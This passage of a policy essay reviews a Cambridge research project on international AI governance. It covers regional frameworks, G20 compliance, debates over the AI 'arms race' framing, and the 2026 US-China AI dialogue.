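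However, the researchers don't show how the pandemic led to the later rules. The G20 adopted its AI principles in 2019, before the pandemic, and African ministers called for an expert group on AI the same year. The researchers cite ASEAN's 2023 plan for a working group on AI governance as part of the post-pandemic phase, but the group's first task included generative AI, so the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause. Five months earlier, Turobov had also explained ASEAN's timing differently, arguing that it had deliberately waited until 2023 to address AI ethics so that it could learn from others' mistakes.

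The paper's advice does not depend on this history. As in their first report, the researchers recommend starting with narrow practical projects, such as predicting floods or teaching people to read. They add a "lead-partner" model, in which the region with the most experience in a field develops the standards and others adapt them. Some of their evidence of regional leadership is thin. For farming in Southeast Asia, they cite the use of AI on hog farms in one Thai province.

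The researchers' most original observation is about very small businesses, which employ about 117 million people in ASEAN countries. Western AI rules usually assume a company with contracts and perhaps a legal department. A street vendor whose loan depends on an algorithm in a payment app has neither, so the researchers suggest regulating the app. This idea seems to be mostly their own, since the ASEAN guideline they cite is about helping such businesses go digital and join the formal economy.

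### Recommendations and replies to objections

The report ends with four priorities for governments:

1. Pay for regulatory sandboxes in ASEAN, African Union and APEC countries.
2. Fund countries at similar stages of development to train one another, with recipients matching the money. The model is South Korea's help with Peru's AI strategy.
3. Create a formal diplomatic process for comparing rules by their outcomes.
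4. Accept that partners will deal with all the major powers at once.

For the third, the researchers draw a contrast with the EU's adequacy decisions, which allow personal data to flow to countries with strong enough protection. They wrongly describe the EU as requiring a partner's law to be identical to its own. The EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that foreign protection need only be "essentially equivalent", so the EU already uses a form of functional equivalence. By the researchers' count, it has made 16 adequacy decisions in seven years, which suggests that the process is slow.

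Turobov and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that pluralism is just fragmentation. They reply that fragmented systems cannot communicate, while plural systems can translate between their different languages. But the translation they describe is largely the process they are asking governments to create.

A second objection is that these frameworks have no enforcement. The reply is that building skills is itself a kind of enforcement, because countries that train together hold each other to account, and that a government without trained staff could not apply strict rules anyway. The point about staff is a good one, but training inspectors doesn't oblige a company to fix a biased system, and the report includes no case in which pressure from other governments has done so.

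They also reject the idea that flexible rules cause a race to the bottom, arguing that the forums compete to build skills and attract good investment. They cite the forums' own commitment to responsible AI as evidence. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* gives reason to doubt this. It reports that ASEAN's draft guide went to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for feedback, and that its business-friendly approach was a setback for the EU's campaign for stricter global rules. ASEAN does seem to have offered companies a lighter alternative, though lighter rules are not necessarily worse.

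The researchers also argue that few other countries will copy the EU's model, which some prefer because it "has teeth", and that rules with high implementation rates achieve more than strict ones that governments ignore. They don't give an implementation rate for any of the four forums.

### Whether governments kept their promises

Researchers at the University of Toronto independently check whether G20 members honour their commitments. In the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) gave all 20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, a score of 100% on AI.

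The promise was easy to keep because members had agreed only to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI, and even verbal support could count towards compliance. Argentina's actions included a seminar on AI and web accessibility. The result shows that rivals kept talking about AI during the war in Ukraine, which supports the project's view that competition need not end cooperation. It does not show whether AI became safer or fairer.

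In the next assessment, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) checked 13 commitments, none of them on AI. Average compliance was 70%, on a scale where 50% means partial compliance. The United States had the lowest overall score, at 27%. The commitment on women in the labour market scored 60%, and the United States, China and France were among the members that failed to meet it, although gender equality was a theme common to all four forums.

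In September 2025, Turobov called the near-term targets in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, due by 2025, "decisive" for whether coordination could move from narrative to practice. *Pragmatic pluralism*, published three months later, doesn't report whether the union met them. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that such regional frameworks also need national commitments and strong state institutions.

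### Whether the convergence will last

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) combined the project's two studies, which together cover 1,041 documents. He argues that negotiated agreements can collapse when relations sour or governments change. He considers unplanned convergence more durable because institutions reach similar priorities by facing similar problems, such as floods and droughts, which continue even if a government dismisses climate science.

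Turobov is right that the problems will persist, but two countries that both worry about floods can each build their own prediction system and never share data. The institutions also did not choose their priorities independently. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, most ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. Turobov wrote in November 2025 that successive G20 presidencies had deliberately built on each other's work and kept AI separate from their other rivalries. They achieved this through negotiation, and he acknowledged that it leaves questions of ownership and market power largely unaddressed.

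The documents end in 2024, so they cannot show how well the convergence survived Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November. The other members adopted a declaration drafted without American input, which a White House official called "shameful", according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* (2025). In the declaration, G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles, welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative and encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". This wording is much closer to the African Union's position on data than to the position the project attributes to the G20.

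Turobov and colleagues suggest that the boycott "paradoxically" demonstrates the G20's value, since members kept working on technical matters. This shows that the other members could continue without the United States. But Turobov and colleagues had presented the G20 as a place where rivals manage their competition, and it cannot do that when one of the two main rivals stays away. The declaration also counts against Turobov's later argument, because the principles that survived were a negotiated text.

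The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and narrowed its agenda. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* listed Chinese objections and the American dispute with South Africa among the obstacles to results. The United States has left South Africa off the guest list for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). It has not invited the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank either, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*. Hosting does confer power, as the project argues, but here the host is a superpower and is using that power to decide who may attend.

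## The argument against the arms race framing, and the replies to it

The project argues against the arms race framing more directly in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology of essays published on 29 June 2026, than in its two studies, which describe what international bodies have written about AI. Harding led the work on the anthology and Krook edited it. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the team had prepared an abridged version for a meeting of the same title at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 January.

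The twelve contributors include Harding, Turobov and Coyle, as well as the president of the project's funder, a military historian, a former foreign minister and a civil rights lawyer. The School presents the collection as a challenge to the race narrative, and none of the essays it summarises defends that narrative. None of the contributors is from a Chinese institution, or from the African and Southeast Asian bodies that Turobov accuses Western policymakers of overlooking.

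### Harding's argument

Harding accepts that countries compete over AI. In an interview for WIRED, Khalili (2026), in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, recorded her calling competition "normal and healthy". Her objection is to what follows when leaders think of it as an arms race:

1. Competition between nations is inevitable, but it can exist alongside cooperation.
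2. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race behave as if they are.
3. Nobody knows where the finish line is, so the only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".
4. Governments become more nationalistic and miss chances to work together, while middle powers line up behind one superpower or the other.

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes the third step from the anthology, along with Harding's description of the framing as "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She made the same point on the BCG Henderson Institute podcast *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, saying "we're making it true by using the analogy".

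The objection that AI has no finish line is weaker than it looks. Britain and Germany had no finish line when they competed to build battleships before 1914, and historians still call that an arms race. Some people also think AI does have something like a finish line, such as a system that improves itself too fast for any rival to catch up. Harding answers that even then, isolationism and nationalism would not make AI safer "or any nation stronger". But a government might well gain strength by keeping advanced chips from a rival, whatever the wider harm.

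Whether belief can create a race depends on what each side wants. If both governments would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, each races only because it expects the other to, and calmer language could change the result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both end up worse off than if they had held back. Calmer language doesn't solve that problem, because each side still gains by breaking a promise to hold back. Harding's argument fits the stag hunt, while her critics mostly describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

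Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects instead that going fast is not clearly good for a country, even on selfish grounds. If the winner gets an AI system that it cannot control, a government has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does. This argument requires much less trust between governments than Harding's does, but it works only if they believe the danger is real.

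Harding proposes a coalition of middle powers. She suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK, which would combine assets such as Canada's minerals, India's scale and British research talent. Without one, she expects the race to end in excessive government control over AI and "a lot of vassal states". When Khalili asked whether fierce competition could coexist with safe development, Harding said it was possible. Asked whether it was likely, she replied only that the language of a race doesn't help people plan.

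### The Space Race analogy

Harding prefers the Space Race as a precedent. It is one of three cases in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, along with the early internet and Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation. There she credits President Johnson, as well as Eisenhower and Kennedy, with the Outer Space Treaty, and calls AI a similar "blank sheet for global norms".

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on international law and technology, Chesterman (2026) considers this an exaggeration. He also finds the book's examples curious for an argument about wider public participation, since Harding attributes much of the success in space to three presidents, and private interests now drive space exploration. He suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control.

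Harding considers nuclear arms control a counterproductive analogy for AI, but the treaty she recommends was partly a nuclear arms control agreement, because it banned nuclear weapons from orbit. UNIDIR's *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025) traces this ban to the same period of restraint as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Neither superpower gave up much by signing in 1967, since both already had ground-based missiles that could reach the other.

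The 1963 treaty also illustrates the problem of verification. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the two sides' positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They never settled it, and instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could check from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

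AI is more like the underground tests. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot reveal whether the computers inside are training a weapons system or recommending films. Inspectors would need access to the machines or to records of how companies used them, and both governments would worry about espionage.

The role of private companies weakens the analogy less. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. Governments could license the largest AI projects in a similar way. Restraint might even begin with the companies. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

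The treaty did not end the rivalry in space, either. Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes a contest to reach the Moon's south pole, driven by companies and security concerns. The White House has drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. In its AI Action Plan, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates to 23 July 2025, it recalls that America won the space race and urges the country to win again on AI.

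### Where the contributors differ

Lawrence Freedman, an emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real strategic need can, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. If he is right, a better metaphor will achieve less than Harding hopes, because the companies and politicians who gain from the race will keep promoting it. Harding partly agrees. She told Khalili that AI companies are complicit because talk of an arms race "accrues power to them", and that opponents of regulation use China as a bogeyman.

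In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Coyle argues that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that people mistakenly see countries the same way. For a country, AI is more like electricity, a technology that can raise productivity almost everywhere. AI also depends on international supply chains. About two-thirds of trade in manufactured items is in components, so no government can easily build everything itself.

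Coyle therefore wants middle powers to work out which foreign suppliers they could not do without, support open-source models, and use public purchasing to help domestic companies. She also wants strict competition policy, and criticises the UK for choosing AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will retreat from enforcing that policy against the dominant technology companies. Her example of a better strategy is Vietnam, which supports its flagship technology company, FPT, and research on local language models while keeping its international partnerships.

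This is the most practical of the published arguments, and much of it would make sense even if the US and China were in an arms race. Its weak point is the comparison with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. Coyle dismisses the idea of superintelligence within a year as "fanciful". But if AI speeds up research, a country that waits to see where its advantage lies could fall behind much faster than one that was slow to install power lines.

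Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, worries more about falling behind, and uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about technological change. His advice could push a government towards more competition, whereas Harding and Coyle stress partnerships. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes a related split over military AI between states that want to deploy it quickly and states that call for risk assessments and human control.

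Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, compares AI with aviation. Airlines and manufacturers test new equipment rigorously and learn from accidents together, and flying has become the safest way to travel. She says AI companies instead treat safety as a hurdle.

The history of aviation supports only part of her case. Another book Chesterman reviews, Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, describes how British and American campaigners tried to put air power under international control between the 1920s and the 1940s. They failed, and only more modest oversight of civil aviation survived. So countries can share safety rules for passenger planes and still compete to build better bombers. Civilian and military uses may be harder to separate in AI because the same model can write a school lesson or help plan an attack.

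Roy Austin, who directs the AI initiative at Howard University's law school, fears a race to the bottom that weakens civil rights and deepens inequality. He wants excluded communities to help design and run AI. Unlike the arguments about diplomacy, his would apply even if China had no AI industry, since a company can cut corners to beat a domestic competitor.

Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, reject the race framing and want governments to judge AI policy by its public benefits. Their own summit shows how difficult this is. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the UK refused to. Chesterman writes that the event at times resembled a trade fair.

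Harding herself has been less absolute. The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* quotes her saying of the arms race narrative, "There is some truth to that". In his July essay, Turobov also called it naive to deny the competition.

### The case that the race is real

Four days before the Jesus College meeting, the US defence secretary signed a memorandum ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that the memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about replacing the components of military systems quickly enough to keep "overmatch", or clear superiority. The memorandum takes the race for granted, so arguments for the arms race framing have to come from other sources.

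The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, opposes relying on agreements with Beijing (NIPP, 2026). It argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations, which its partners enforce as law. Agreements on AI would therefore probably disadvantage the United States and do little to calm the rivalry.

This is a serious reply to Harding, because an agreement that only one side keeps is worse for that side than no agreement. But it is weaker against agreements that China would want to keep anyway. For example, neither government wants an AI accident to start a war, so both would benefit from agreeing to warn each other.

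In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits restrain them. He agrees with the Cambridge project that the situation is dangerous, but he treats the race as a fact. In June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

*The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the US and China really are in a contest that whoever finishes first will win, but that other countries are playing a different game, since they can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models. This would justify much of what Harding and Coyle recommend for middle powers without requiring Washington or Beijing to change its mind.

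How much a lead matters depends partly on how long it lasts. The same institute observes that open models, which anyone can download, have repeatedly caught up with the most advanced ones within months. A lead that short would be worth little in most industries, but it could be decisive in a cyberattack, or if each generation of AI greatly speeds up the development of the next.

Security scholars disagree about this too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents a debate over whether the main danger is the uncertain period before human-level AI or the speed of the race. It also covers whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mostly make destructive tools more widely available. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes the comparison with arms races because AI accounts for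 only about 1% of the US defence budget. He instead describes a competition to adopt AI faster than the other side. However, private companies provide most of the money for AI, so military budgets understate the resources going into the competition.

### Whether the framing changes policy

Besides evidence that politicians use the phrase "arms race", Harding needs cases in which the phrase itself, rather than the rivalry behind it, led a government to act differently.

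The anecdotal evidence is strong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who says it is an "open secret" in Washington that if you attach the word China to anything, "you can get it done". This suggests that lobbyists can win support for a policy they wanted for other reasons by invoking China. The article also cites evidence that the race story misrepresents China's priorities in AI. If so, American officials may be responding to a rival they have partly imagined, as they did when they overestimated Soviet missile strength before the Space Race. That would be the best support for Harding's claim, although officials who corrected the mistake might still find plenty to worry about.

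Harding told Khalili that the Trump administration's nationalist rhetoric and its attempt to restrict exports of American models were symptoms of the arms race framing. Export controls do fit the rule against helping anyone else speed up. But Khalili also mentioned that the administration had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market, and a government that thought only about winning would be unlikely to hold back one of its own leading companies.

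The timing is also a problem for the argument. Harding says the idea of an AI arms race became accepted wisdom very quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the United States had imposed its main restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the month before. The race narrative was already circulating among officials and may have influenced them, but fear of China's military was an independent reason for the restrictions.

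Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents a matrix in which the best American strategy depends partly on whether China is racing and how hard it is to catch up. It adds that policymakers' own decisions can affect which of these situations arises, "at least on the margins". This is a more modest version of Harding's self-fulfilling prophecy argument and is probably easier to defend.

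The project's concern has some support from outside Cambridge. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) took a warning from Anthropic about AI's dangers seriously, but argued that it should not become a pretext for protecting American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The argument had a rough test in September. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

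The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept the words "AI Dialogue". The two versions were otherwise almost identical.

Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Presidents Biden and Xi had made a more specific agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

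The Cambridge researchers can reasonably say the talks show that competition and cooperation coexist. The talks also refute the strongest claim for the race framing, that rivals have nothing to discuss until one of them wins. But they count against part of Harding's argument too, because Trump's administration agreed to a dialogue even though it had spent more than a year describing AI as a race.

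Sceptics can point out that neither side gave up much. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* described the Washington summit as short on breakthroughs. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. On this view, an incident channel is a sensible precaution for countries that expect to keep racing.

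The project advised starting in low-risk fields such as health and farming, but Trump and Xi began with AI's risks and with incidents, where the danger gave both of them a reason to talk. The middle powers took no part, and Harding has yet to see them form a coalition. The incident channel will matter more if one government uses it to report a failure it would rather have kept secret.
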